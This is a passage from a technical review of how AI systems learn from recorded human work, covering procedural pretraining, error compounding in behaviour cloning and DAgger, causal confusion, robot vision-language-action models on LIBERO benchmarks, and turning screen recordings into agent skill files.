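| Attention from removing repeats, MLP from the automaton | 94.4 | 80.3 | 82.9 | 99.4 |

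Some pretraining made the model worse at later tasks. Learning to remove repeats, for instance, lowered its score on reversed addition from 76.4% to 44.6% when it kept all its pretrained weights. Learning a procedure from one kind of sequence can therefore help or hinder learning another, depending on how much the two have in common.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether such a warm-up would help with ordinary text. They gave small language models about 2 million tokens of procedural data before 655 million tokens of web text, a billion of code or 1.6 billion of school-style mathematics. This added only 0.1 to 0.3% more data but improved the models' predictions in all three cases. With a warm-up of 2 to 10 million tokens, models needed only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to match the loss of models trained without one.

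The benefit of the procedural data persisted in a model with 1.3 billion weights. Its perplexity on web text, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, fell from 28.8 to 27.3. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers for pure code and from the MLP layers for ordinary language. The MLP result is surprising because researchers usually associate those layers with stored facts, and the procedural data contained none.

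These models had seen little text for their size. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained a model with 254 million weights on 100 billion tokens, far more than in the earlier tests. A warm-up on sorting, removing repeats and merging lists lowered final perplexity by only 0.85%. On 17 tests of skills such as string operations and reading comprehension, the model averaged 76.8%, slightly below the 77.3% of a model with no warm-up. The study did not exactly replicate the earlier tests, since it mixed three kinds of data and used about 2.5 billion procedural tokens instead of a few million. But the results suggest that much of the advantage from training on simple algorithms may fade with enough ordinary text.

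A warm-up on step-by-step logical derivations did better, raising the average to 87.4%. The choice of tests may have favoured the warm-ups somewhat, because the researchers kept only tests on which at least one model with a warm-up had reached 80%. Even so, a gap of ten points after 100 billion tokens is substantial. Derivations require a model to track variables and combine earlier results, which may be closer than sorting to what ordinary text demands.

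These experiments show that a network can learn reusable operations from prediction alone, even when the data contains no facts to memorise. They provide less evidence about complete skills because the models needed further training before they could do anything useful.

### What written text leaves out

People usually publish the finished version of their work. A textbook shows the correct solution without the author's abandoned attempts, and a company's accounts show each charge matched to the right receipt. Writers also leave out what seems too obvious to mention, along with the tacit knowledge that Polanyi thought nobody could put into words. Text also doesn't respond to its reader, so a model can train on thousands of descriptions of how to fix a program without ever changing a program and seeing the resulting error message.

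Software developers leave more traces of their work than most people, so several projects in 2026 have tried to restore the missing material in software. In *Understanding by Reconstruction*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took about 300,000 finished software projects and had a language model invent the process behind each one, including a plan, the order of the files and the reasoning before each piece of code. They kept a revision to the reasoning only if it made the real code easier to predict. They then continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on a data mixture that included these reconstructions.

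Zeng and colleagues report gains in coding and reasoning, but the improvement over training on the plain code was small on tests with long inputs. At the longest length, about 65,000 tokens, the average score rose from 61.0 to 61.8 on one benchmark and from 57.1 to 57.8 on another. The reconstructions also contain little real debugging, because the method replaces whatever the imagined developer writes with the project's finished file. A language model also can't be relied on to supply know-how that people never wrote down, since it learned from text with the same gaps.

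*QVAC Genesis III* (2026) adds failed attempts to a pretraining collection for science and mathematics. One model answers questions, and a second model turns the wrong answers into short lessons that explain the likely mistake and give a correct solution. The errors are real, but a model made them, and the second model's explanation of each one is a guess.

*daVinci-Dev* (2026) goes furthest towards including the effects of actions. It argues that a record of code changes shows which files a developer edited, but not how the developer found them or how test results led to revisions. It reconstructs 68.6 billion tokens of this work from pull requests, putting the problem, the relevant files and the successive edits in order. It adds 3.1 billion tokens from both failed and successful runs of an AI agent working on real programs, with the actual error messages and test results.

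After this training and some fine-tuning, models with 32 billion and 72 billion weights solved 56.1% and 58.5% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the best results among openly published training methods of this kind for models of their size. These results reflect the whole training process, so they don't show how much the failed runs contributed. The recordings show what happened after another agent's actions, so a model trained on them may still be unprepared for its own mistakes.

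## Why do errors grow when a system copies an expert?

A policy trained on recordings of an expert learns from situations the expert got into. Its own actions determine what it encounters next, so one wrong action can take it somewhere the expert never went, where its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

### From one mistake to many

Let ℓ(s, π) be 1 if the policy π chooses a different action from the expert in situation s, and 0 if it chooses the same one. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that minimises

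E[ℓ(s, π)], with s drawn from d(π*),

where π* is the expert's policy and d(π*) is the distribution of situations it leads to. (In practice, training usually minimises −log π(a | s) or the squared distance between actions, which are easier to optimise.) In use, however, the situations come from d(π), the distribution that the learned policy produces. A policy can have a tiny loss on the expert's situations and a large one on its own.

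Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Suppose a task has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy errs in a share e of the expert's situations. Until its first mistake, the policy meets the same situations as the expert. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ, the policy's error rate on the expert's situations at that step. A first mistake can spoil at most T steps, so the expected extra cost is at most

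e₁T + e₂T + … + e_T·T = T × (Te) = eT².

The actual number of wrong steps depends on whether the policy recovers from its mistakes. If it has a chance e of erring at each step until its first mistake and gets every step wrong after that, the expected number of wrong steps is the sum of 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ for t from 1 to T. If it recovers immediately after each mistake, the expected number is eT. The table gives the results for e = 0.001.

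| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers at once | 0.1 | 1 |
| Each mistake spoils ten steps | about 1 | about 10 |
| Never recovers | 4.9 | 368 |
| Upper bound, eT² | 10 | 1,000 |

If the system never recovers from a mistake, a task ten times longer produces about 75 times as many wrong steps. The bound is roughly double the result for 100 steps because it also covers a policy that makes all its mistakes at the start, where they do the most harm.

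A van that has drifted a little can steer back, so a driving policy might belong in one of the upper rows. But the policy must learn to steer back, which is why Pomerleau added shifted camera images to ALVINN's training data.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

A more general remedy is to collect examples from the situations that the learner actually reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which does this in rounds:

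1. The expert performs the task, and engineers train a first policy on the recording.
2. The policy performs the task, and the engineers record the situations it reaches.
3. The expert gives the action that he or she would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The engineers add these answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.

The final policy is the one that performs best in validation. For expense reports, the system would work on a copy of the ledger. When it posted a hotel bill to the wrong account, the clerk would show it how to reverse the entry, a step the clerk's own recordings probably never included.

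DAgger's guarantee depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A policy with error rate e in the situations it reaches itself has an extra cost of at most uTe. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. If the expert can't recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to eT². The guarantee also requires that some policy of the chosen type can fit all the collected corrections, and the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uT.

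Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space. A person supplied the correct steering for each image, and a simple linear controller learned from about 1,000 images per lap. Trained only on the person's own laps, the controller kept falling off the track, and more laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds of training and never fell after 15.

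In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles, and its training data had no examples of how to get free. DAgger's later rounds supplied those examples. Letting the expert take some of the actions in the early rounds helped slightly, because otherwise much of the new data showed Mario stuck in the same place.

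The gain was smaller in a test of reading handwritten words one letter at a time, with the previous letter as a clue. A model trained with the correct previous letter identified 83.6% of characters. DAgger raised this to 85.5% by training the model with its own, sometimes mistaken, guesses as the clue. An error did less damage here because it changed only the clue for the next decision and left the image of the next letter unchanged.

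This method takes a great deal of expert time. Fifteen rounds on the kart track required about 15,000 steering labels, for one track and a very simple controller. The expert also has to judge what to do without being in control, which is probably harder for steering than for bookkeeping. And the learner has to act while it is still bad at the task. That is harmless in a game that puts the kart back on the track, but it would be unacceptable in traffic or in a firm's real accounts.

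### When a longer task need not be harder

Plain copying may do better than the eT² bound suggests. In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra analysed whole runs instead of single steps. Let δ be the chance that the policy departs from the expert at any point in a run, and let R be the largest total drop in performance that a departure can cause. The expected drop is then at most Rδ, which doesn't depend directly on T.

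The logarithmic loss adds up −log π(a | s) over every step of a demonstration, so minimising it makes the demonstrated run as a whole as probable as possible. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, δ then shrinks roughly in proportion to log|Π|/n, where n is the number of complete demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner is choosing between. This is consistent with the older result. Longer tasks go wrong more often if e is fixed at 0.001, but longer demonstrations also contain more examples, so e can fall as T grows if n is fixed.

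The result holds only if one of the policies the learner can choose from matches the expert, a longer task does not require choosing from a much larger set of policies, and R stays the same. If a clerk follows the same procedure throughout, copying the clerk for twelve months is no harder than for one, but a new procedure every month would give the learner more to learn. R stays the same if only success or failure counts. If every step carries its own penalty, R grows with T and the extra penalty can grow in proportion.

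The learner must also be able to match the expert's actions exactly, which is possible when the action is a word or a button but not when it is a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives the example of a learner that estimates a smooth curve from n exact points. The learner can get within about 1/n of the right value, but its chance of hitting that value exactly is zero. If δ counts every inexact match as an error, it equals 1 however much data the learner has, and the bound is useless.

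A learner's small errors can grow exponentially. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed a family of control tasks in which a learner can have a small error on the expert's data, but its error when it performs the task itself grows by a factor of at least 1.05 per step until it reaches a ceiling. At 1.05 per step, the error would grow about 130-fold over 100 steps and about 17,000-fold over 200.

A simplified version of the argument has a single quantity x, the distance from the correct course. At each step, x becomes either ρx + u or −ρx + u, where u is now the policy's action and ρ is, say, 1.2. The expert knows which rule applies, but the learner doesn't. The expert keeps x at zero, so the demonstrations look the same under both rules.

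Suppose the learner starts 0.001 off course. Near zero, any smooth policy acts approximately like u = kx for some k, so each step multiplies x by 1.2 + k under one rule and by k − 1.2 under the other. For any k, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of 1.2 or more. If the deviation grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, it passes 1 after 38 steps.

Doing nothing also fails in this simplified system, but it would be safe in the full construction, where the system returns to its course by itself. There, the learner goes wrong because it has to act to match the expert, and its actions destabilise the system.

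The two results therefore differ first in whether an exact match is possible. The exponential result for stable systems also requires that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions and can't experiment, and that the demonstrations cover a narrow range of situations. It further requires that the policy is smooth, has no memory and adds at most a fixed kind of random noise to its actions.

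Relaxing these conditions can help. In the simplified example, a policy that also uses the previous step can determine from the change in x which rule applies. Demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's course also prevent errors from growing exponentially, even for simple policies. But if the system is unstable without control, then on some tasks no method that learns only from recordings can prevent exponential growth.

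Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their difficult system. As they trained an ordinary cloned policy, its error on held-out demonstrations fell while its error in use rose. Random actions worked better than any of the learned policies. Two common robotics techniques reduced the problem: action chunking, where the policy commits to several actions at a time, and diffusion policies, which draw actions from a learned distribution that can have several peaks. The results show that a policy can score well on recorded data and still perform poorly in use, but they don't show how often real robots face this problem, because the system was designed to be hard.

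### Learning the wrong cue

A copied policy can also fail because it responds to the wrong feature of a situation. Pim de Haan and colleagues named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines it as a case in which the learner has access to all the inputs the expert used but does not know which of them caused the expert's actions.

Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light and a camera records ten images a second. In 299 of the 300 images, the right action is to stay put. A policy given the car's speed can get all 299 right with the rule "if stopped, stay stopped", but it will never drive off when the light turns green. Researchers call this the inertia problem. In the related copycat problem, a policy given earlier observations learns to repeat its last action.

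*CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may locate the cup by looking at the bowl, which works until somebody moves the bowl. An expense system could make the same mistake if the accounting software put a tick beside each charge the clerk had approved and the ticks were visible in the training data. The system might learn to approve charges with ticks, but the charges on a new statement would have none.

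More demonstrations of the same kind don't remove such a shortcut, because it works in those too. De Haan's group therefore trained policies that relied on different combinations of inputs, then used targeted interventions to find the right combination. The number of combinations doubles with each added input, from 1,024 for ten inputs to more than a billion for thirty. The group tested this method only in simplified settings, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) points out that these had a misleading input deliberately added. That paper deals only with the copycat problem, where the misleading input is known to be the previous action, so its method is simpler and can work entirely from recordings.

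DAgger can help here too. If the policy sits at a green light, the expert labels those images "go", and the rule about stopped cars no longer fits the data. But labeling takes a lot of expert time, and there is still no general solution that requires little effort. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews the forms of the problem and finds that each has needed its own fix, and that no fix has been shown to work on another form. It also notes that some researchers attribute the same failures to distribution shift instead of causal confusion. The two explanations are compatible, since relying on a wrong cue does no harm until the situation changes.

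### Experts who know too much

Sometimes the expert acts on information that the system doesn't have. For example, a clerk might skip a taxi fare because a colleague has phoned to promise the receipt. The system can learn from screen recordings how often clerks skip taxi fares, but not when to skip one. It also gets no example of asking the colleague, which is what it should do.

A well-informed expert may demonstrate too little, even when the learner has the same information. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) proposes hiding part of the task from the demonstrator. In one test, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. An expert who can see the whole maze goes directly to the cheese, so the recording shows the solution to that maze but little about how to search. The "blindfolded" expert could see only the mouse's immediate surroundings and had to explore.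 The learner still received the complete image and a memory of earlier steps, because exploring depends on where one has already been.

The researchers collected 4,000 demonstrations from 200 mazes. They also tested a maze game with locks and keys, and a real robot inserting pegs into holes of different shapes. For the robot's "blindfolded" demonstrations, they hid the shape of the hole from the operator. In the games and the robot task, policies that copied blindfolded experts did better on new cases than policies that copied fully informed experts.

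One term in their bound on the policy's shortfall suggests why. It is proportional to √(I/m), where m is the number of tasks in the demonstrations and I measures how much the expert's actions depend on information about the particular task. Halving I therefore reduces this term as much as doubling the number of tasks. The theorem assumes a finite set of actions, so it doesn't cover the continuous movements of a robot arm.

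However, a blindfolded expert takes longer and may do the task less well. If the hidden information is essential and cannot be discovered, the blindfold only makes the demonstrations worse. For expense reports, a comparable approach would be to record a competent clerk from another office, who would have to look up who approves exceptions and ask colleagues about missing receipts. The recording would include those steps.

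### Can a copier beat its teachers?

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that imitation learning is not generally meant to produce a system that outperforms its expert. But they note that when the expert is a slow algorithm, a network trained to copy it can be faster and can handle larger problems than the algorithm could in practice. Some methods also add a mechanism for improving on poor demonstrations. Even without such a mechanism, copying can sometimes produce better decisions than any of the teachers made, if there are many teachers and they make different mistakes.

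*Transcendence* (2024), by Edwin Zhang and colleagues, showed that chess models can outperform the players they copy. The researchers trained transformers on records of games between people rated no higher than a set limit. The models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 played above those ratings when they chose their most probable moves. A model with a limit of 1,500 did not, which the researchers linked to less variety in its training data.

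Suppose that in some position 55% of the players find the best move, while the other 45% are divided equally among three different blunders. A model that copies this mixture exactly will play the best move 55% of the time, no better than the players as a group. But engineers can adjust how the model chooses, using a setting called temperature, τ. It replaces each probability pᵢ with

pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ).

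At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the best move's share rises to 82%, because 0.55² is much larger than 3 × 0.15². As τ approaches zero, the model plays the best move every time. This is like a vote among the players, which the best move wins because the blunders are split among different moves. To beat the strongest player, the model has to gain more from such votes over the whole game than it loses in positions where that player would choose a better move than the majority.

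Lowering the temperature also makes shared mistakes worse. If 55% of the players make the same mistake in a position, a model at a low enough temperature makes it almost every time. Favoring the most common move also can't find a good move that is missing from the training data, or reliably pick out one that only a few players know. Identifying those moves takes another signal, such as the results of the model's own attempts.

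The method also requires choosing the most common action rather than the average one. If half the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right, a policy trained to minimise squared error may average the two and steer into the tree.

If twelve clerks each post a few charges to the wrong account, and the charges differ from clerk to clerk, a system that copies all of them could make fewer errors than the best clerk. But if all twelve treat a second taxi fare as a duplicate without checking for a return journey, the system will do the same.

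## How well do robots and computer-use agents learn from recorded human work?

Robots and computer-use agents (AI systems that operate ordinary software through its screen, mouse and keyboard) can learn from recordings of people at work, and they often repeat the recorded task well. Many robot policies also still work under new lighting or against a new background, but fail when two objects swap places. Instructions that an AI agent writes from a recording of software use have carried over better to changed tasks, though researchers have tested them on milder changes.

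### From recording to training data

Behaviour cloning needs an action for every recorded situation. For robots, engineers usually collect these actions by teleoperation. A person moves the robot arm with a hand controller or a second, matching arm, while a computer logs the camera images, the arm's position and the commands sent to the arm. The robot can execute the recorded actions without translation, but every hour of data takes up a robot and an operator.

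Video of people is much cheaper. Companies now pay workers to film themselves doing manual tasks such as folding laundry, often with a camera strapped to the head. The video shows the hands and the objects but contains no robot commands, so engineers have to estimate how the hands moved and convert that into movements for a gripper, which usually has fewer fingers. The video also doesn't show how hard the person squeezed.

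For software, a program can log clicks and keystrokes along with the screen. Some recorders also save the accessibility tree, the list of buttons and fields that an application provides for screen readers, so the log can show that the person clicked "Submit" and not just the coordinates of the click.

Collecting such recordings from ordinary work raises privacy problems. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers that logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took periodic screenshots (eWeek, *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements for AI Training*, 2026). Staff complained about privacy, battery life and internet use, and Meta announced changes (IBTimes UK, *Meta Isn't Scrapping Its Controversial Employee Tracking Programme*). In June it paused the programme because a security review had found that the recordings were far more widely accessible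 inside the company than intended (Malwarebytes, *Meta pauses controversial employee-tracking program after security review*, 2026). The exposed material included employees' conversations and performance data, HR Brew reports, though Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed it improperly.

### Inferring actions from video

Most video online comes without any record of the actions. OpenAI found a way around this for the game Minecraft. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, first paid people to play while software logged their keys and mouse. They used 1,962 hours of this play to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action at time t from the whole clip:

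p(aₜ | o₁, …, o_T),

where o₁ to o_T are the frames. A policy has only the frames up to the present, π(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ), so it must predict what the player will decide to do. The inverse model has an easier job. If a menu opens in the next frame, the player probably pressed the key that opens it. The inverse model needed roughly a hundredth as much data as behaviour cloning to reach the same accuracy. On new recordings it identified 90.6% of keypresses correctly.

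The researchers then used it to label about 70,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, and trained a policy on the labelled video by ordinary behaviour cloning. The policy learned to chop down trees, turn the logs into planks and build a crafting table, which takes a proficient player about 50 seconds and 970 actions. It was far less reliable than people, making an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players.

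After further training on recordings of the game's first few minutes, the policy could make stone tools. Reinforcement learning, in which the policy practised in the game itself, got it to diamond tools, which take proficient players more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. Without the skill learned from videos, practice would have produced almost no successes to learn from. Collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and a policy that attacked at random half the time would manage that about once in a quintillion tries (0.5^60).

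Minecraft suited this method because the people in the videos used the same keyboard and mouse controls as the policy. People using office software also share these controls with a computer-use agent, but a person folding a towel doesn't share a robot's controls.

### How a vision-language-action model learns

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). To build one, engineers start with a vision-language model trained on images and text, and usually add a second network, called an action expert, that outputs movements. They train the resulting model on large collections of robot recordings, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of demonstrations of the target tasks.

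Each training example contains the current camera images s (with the robot's own position), an instruction c and the next several actions a, which the model learns to output as one chunk. Many VLAs learn by flow matching. Training mixes the demonstrated actions with random noise z,

xₜ = (1 − t)z + ta,

with t between 0 and 1, and adjusts the network v to minimise

E‖v(xₜ, t, s, c) − (a − z)‖².

The network learns which direction leads from noise towards the demonstrated actions. When it runs, it starts from fresh noise and follows that direction in a few steps. Because different noise can lead to different actions, the policy can pass a tree on the left or on the right without averaging the two. But this is still behaviour cloning. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* that a standard VLA learns from the actions alone and ignores the recorded images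 of what happened next.

A robot model can fail to apply a skill it learned on one object to another, even when it has been trained on both objects. The hope was that a model that already recognises a mug would need demonstrations only to learn how to pick one up. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested this on a real robot arm in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*. In one test, they trained policies to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 centimetres, then asked for each skill on the other object, such as rotating the banana. π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, was almost perfect on the two trained tasks but could not reliably do the swapped ones. The researchers' own model could, and it receives the object's location and the name of the skill as separate inputs, which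 makes it harder to learn that "rotate" applies only to carrots.

### Memorised movements in LIBERO

LIBERO is the standard simulated test for VLAs. It has 130 household tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Researchers usually report results on 40 of them, and good models succeed more than 90% of the time. However, the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects' starting positions shift by amounts too small to notice.

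In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes, one at a time: they altered the objects' appearance, moved the objects, reworded the instruction, asked for a different task or replaced the surroundings. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0, which did well on the standard test, fell to zero on almost every test with moved objects. π0.5 did somewhat better, reaching 38% on one group of tasks.

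The models' failures suggest that they had memorised movements. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the robot still reached for the place where it usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they put a can of soup there, the robot picked up the soup. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx". One model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when given both tasks in a single instruction.

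A high average score can hide a model's reliance on memorised movements. Changing an object's colour or rewording the instruction leaves the memorised movement correct, so a model that only replays movements still passes those tests. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that OpenVLA scores 52% overall on LIBERO-PRO, although it solved none of the tests with moved objects or changed tasks.

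π0.5's published score of about 1% on the benchmark's changed tasks is partly an artefact of which instruction the policy receives. In a later evaluation that used the instruction stored with each changed task, π0.5 scored 26%, still far below its 97% on the standard test.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used corrected instructions and examined what π0.5 did when it failed. In 381 attempts at altered tasks, the model repeated the original task's behaviour 52% of the time and the behaviour of another trained task 15% of the time. It moved without a coherent plan in only 4% of attempts. The model therefore responded to instructions, but often with behaviour it had learned for a different task.

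When the researchers moved the target by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it, so the model wasn't replaying fixed coordinates either. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the arm followed whichever object was now near the target's old place, even though the instruction named the other one. The model had learned to adjust a movement visually, but not to choose the movement based on the instruction and the scene.

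Chen and colleagues tested whether this choice depended on the network's internal state by replacing part of that state with the corresponding part produced by a different task. The arm then ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 attempts, but it never completed that task. Without the replacement, the arm never ended up nearer that object.

The training data explain much of this. In LIBERO, an instruction nearly always comes with the same layout and much the same movement, so a policy that recalls a movement from the instruction fits the demonstrations as well as one that finds the named object. The coffee robot that located the cup by looking at the bowl had learned the same kind of shortcut. More demonstrations of the same kind did not fix the problem. Even with all the original data, success on swapped objects and changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below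 the standard score.

Pairing each demonstration with another that had the same instruction but needed a different movement helped. Such pairs, together with a training method that used both halves in the same update, raised π0.5's success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, with 400 demonstrations for each method, success at new positions rose from 3 in 40 to 35 in 40. But the two scenes in a pair had to look different. Mirroring some scenes from front to back kept the main landmarks in similar parts of the image while changing the correct movement, and success on the ordinary test fell from 94% to 24%.

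Singh and Kanjilal varied the data more aggressively. In the simulator they moved and rotated every object, then moved the recorded path of the gripper along with the object it was handling. If matrices G and O give the original positions and orientations of the gripper and the object, and O′ gives the object's new one, the gripper's new one is

G′ = O′O⁻¹G.

They replayed each altered demonstration and kept it only if the task succeeded, which left 132,610 for training. The altered demonstrations resemble Pomerleau's shifted camera images. Their small policy also receives a list of the objects and their positions. In three of the four groups of tasks, it succeeded in 51 to 94% of tests with swapped objects, while no earlier VLA had exceeded 20%. When they shuffled the listed positions but left the camera images correct, its success on one group fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so it was evidently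 using the positions. It did worst on some tasks with altered appearances, and the new data had not varied appearance.

### Which changes do newer models withstand?

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, including several that LIBERO-PRO leaves out, such as a different camera angle or a different starting pose for the arm. The table shows the success rates of two of those models, π0 and OpenVLA-OFT, which scored 94% and 97% on the standard test, and of two models from 2026. The results for ABot-M0 come from *RoboSeed* (2026), and those for ΔWAM come from the paper of the same name (2026).

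| Model | Camera angle | Arm's starting pose | Reworded instruction | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 83.9 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 96.2 | 91.2 | 86.8 | 94.1 |

ΔWAM almost always succeeds when the starting pose changes, but it does no better than ABot-M0 with a new camera angle, and it succeeded in only 58.4% of tests with a changed layout. Changes to the scene's geometry remain the hardest for it.

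A model can score well on reworded instructions without using them. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its performance on one group of tasks hardly changed, because the scene alone was enough to identify the task. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, its success rate fell almost to zero. Models with a camera on the robot's wrist tolerated changes in lighting because that camera kept a close view of the object. Three of them still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts when the researchers blacked out the main camera.

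The standard test is now too easy to show these differences. Yu and colleagues trained the same policy in two ways to anticipate what its camera would see next. One version generated future video, and the other predicted a compressed description of the future frames. They scored 97.0% and 98.2% on the standard test, but 55.3% and 64.5% under LIBERO-Plus's changes.

### Robots without demonstrations

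A general reasoning model can also control a robot directly. It receives the camera images, reasons in words and outputs the gripper's next position, which ordinary control software turns into joint movements. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model that had learned from images and text, by trial and error in simulation. The model received no robot demonstrations, and its only reward was 1 if the simulator reported success and 0 if not.

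The reasoning model's success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%. This is well below π0.5's 97%, but the reasoning model's success rate fell much less when the task changed. It succeeded in 57.5% of attempts with swapped objects, compared with 20.8% for π0.5, and in 57.4% with a new task in a familiar scene. Tang and colleagues compare this last figure with π0.5's 0.75% in the original LIBERO-PRO results. The 26% that π0.5 achieved with corrected instructions is a fairer comparison, though it is still far below the reasoning model's 57.4%.

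For the real-world test, the researchers gave the model more practice on two simulated tasks, picking up objects and aligning blocks. They then tested it on those tasks with a two-armed robot it had never controlled. It succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, while the untrained model succeeded in none. A version that had practised only on LIBERO, with a different robot and different tasks, succeeded in 7.

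The comparison doesn't show whether practice teaches more general skills than demonstrations do, because the two models also differ in size, in earlier training and in whether they reason before moving. Reasoning clearly matters. At a low effort setting, the trained model scored only 21.9% on LIBERO. Under the same protocol, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% at its highest setting and 49.3% at medium. Reasoning also slows the trained model, which reasons for about four seconds before each move even on very fast hardware.

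Another way to control a robot is to have a coding agent write a program, run it, and revise it after seeing what went wrong. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied one part of this process at a time over nine simulated tasks, 631 configurations and about 28,000 runs. To compare models, they gave the agents five tasks, a library of general routines and task-specific skills written by human experts, and two rounds of feedback.

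Models that began at the same level improved by very different amounts. On new instances of the tasks, the first programs by Claude Opus 5 (at its "xhigh" effort setting) and Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 45% of the time. After two rounds, Opus 5 had reached 74% and Sonnet 5 only 46%. A program by human experts scored 82%. Opus 5 had written 24% of the lines in its first program itself, while the models that improved least had written 4 to 7% and copied the rest from the library. The researchers concluded that expert skills limit what weaker models do but give stronger models something to build on. This may well be right, but the evidence is a correlation across a handful of models.

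The form of the feedback also mattered. In another experiment, the agent received reports on either each whole attempt, each motion, or each meaningful step, such as locating an object. The table gives the success rates on new instances, in percent.

| Feedback | All five tasks | Hang a tool | Pack syringes | Mesh gears | Insert a USB-C plug | Route a cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first program) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
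| On the whole attempt | 25 | 7 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 17 |
| On every motion | 36 | 45 | 55 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| On each meaningful step | 52 | 90 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 27 |

When the wrench missed its hook, an agent given feedback only on the whole attempt kept rewriting the final reach. Step-by-step feedback showed that the mistake came earlier, in the program's estimate of where the wrench's ring was. For packing syringes, however, feedback on whole attempts worked best.

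The study also tested a curriculum in which agents first wrote programs that used exact information from the simulator, then had to adapt them to camera images. The earlier program was sometimes a useful starting point, but agents tended to patch it instead of reorganising it. This held them back when the program relied on precision that the cameras couldn't provide.

### Turning screen recordings into instructions

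Screen recordings can be used to train a policy, but an agent can also turn them into a skill file. *Work2Skill* (2026) tests the second approach with 350 recordings of people doing computer tasks, totaling about eight and a half hours. Of these, 64 cover personal and office tasks from the benchmark MyPCBench, and 286 cover general computer tasks from the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. The researchers discarded recordings that omitted key steps or ended in the wrong state.

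A language model reads the log of actions, opens the images or video clips it needs, and writes instructions. It has to replace details of the recorded case with general descriptions, while keeping the rules, the order of steps that depend on each other, and the checks that the task is complete. A second agent, usually running the same model, then receives the instructions in its prompt and does the task without access to the recording.

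With these skill files, average scores rose by 4.7 to 10.5 points out of 100 on MyPCBench and by 3.1 to 7.5 on OSWorld-Verified, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 fully completed 48% of the MyPCBench tasks, up from 23%. But people had demonstrated these same tasks, so a skill file could have helped simply by containing the solution. The researchers therefore made a variant of each MyPCBench task, such as a flight booking with a new destination, date and seat preference, and reused the original skill files. The table gives the average scores.

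| Model | Recorded tasks, no skill file | Recorded tasks, with skill file | Variants, no skill file | Variants, with skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 73.5 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.5 | 86.2 | 83.3 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.4 | 44.6 | 42.9 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.3 | 34.1 | 27.8 | 36.3 |

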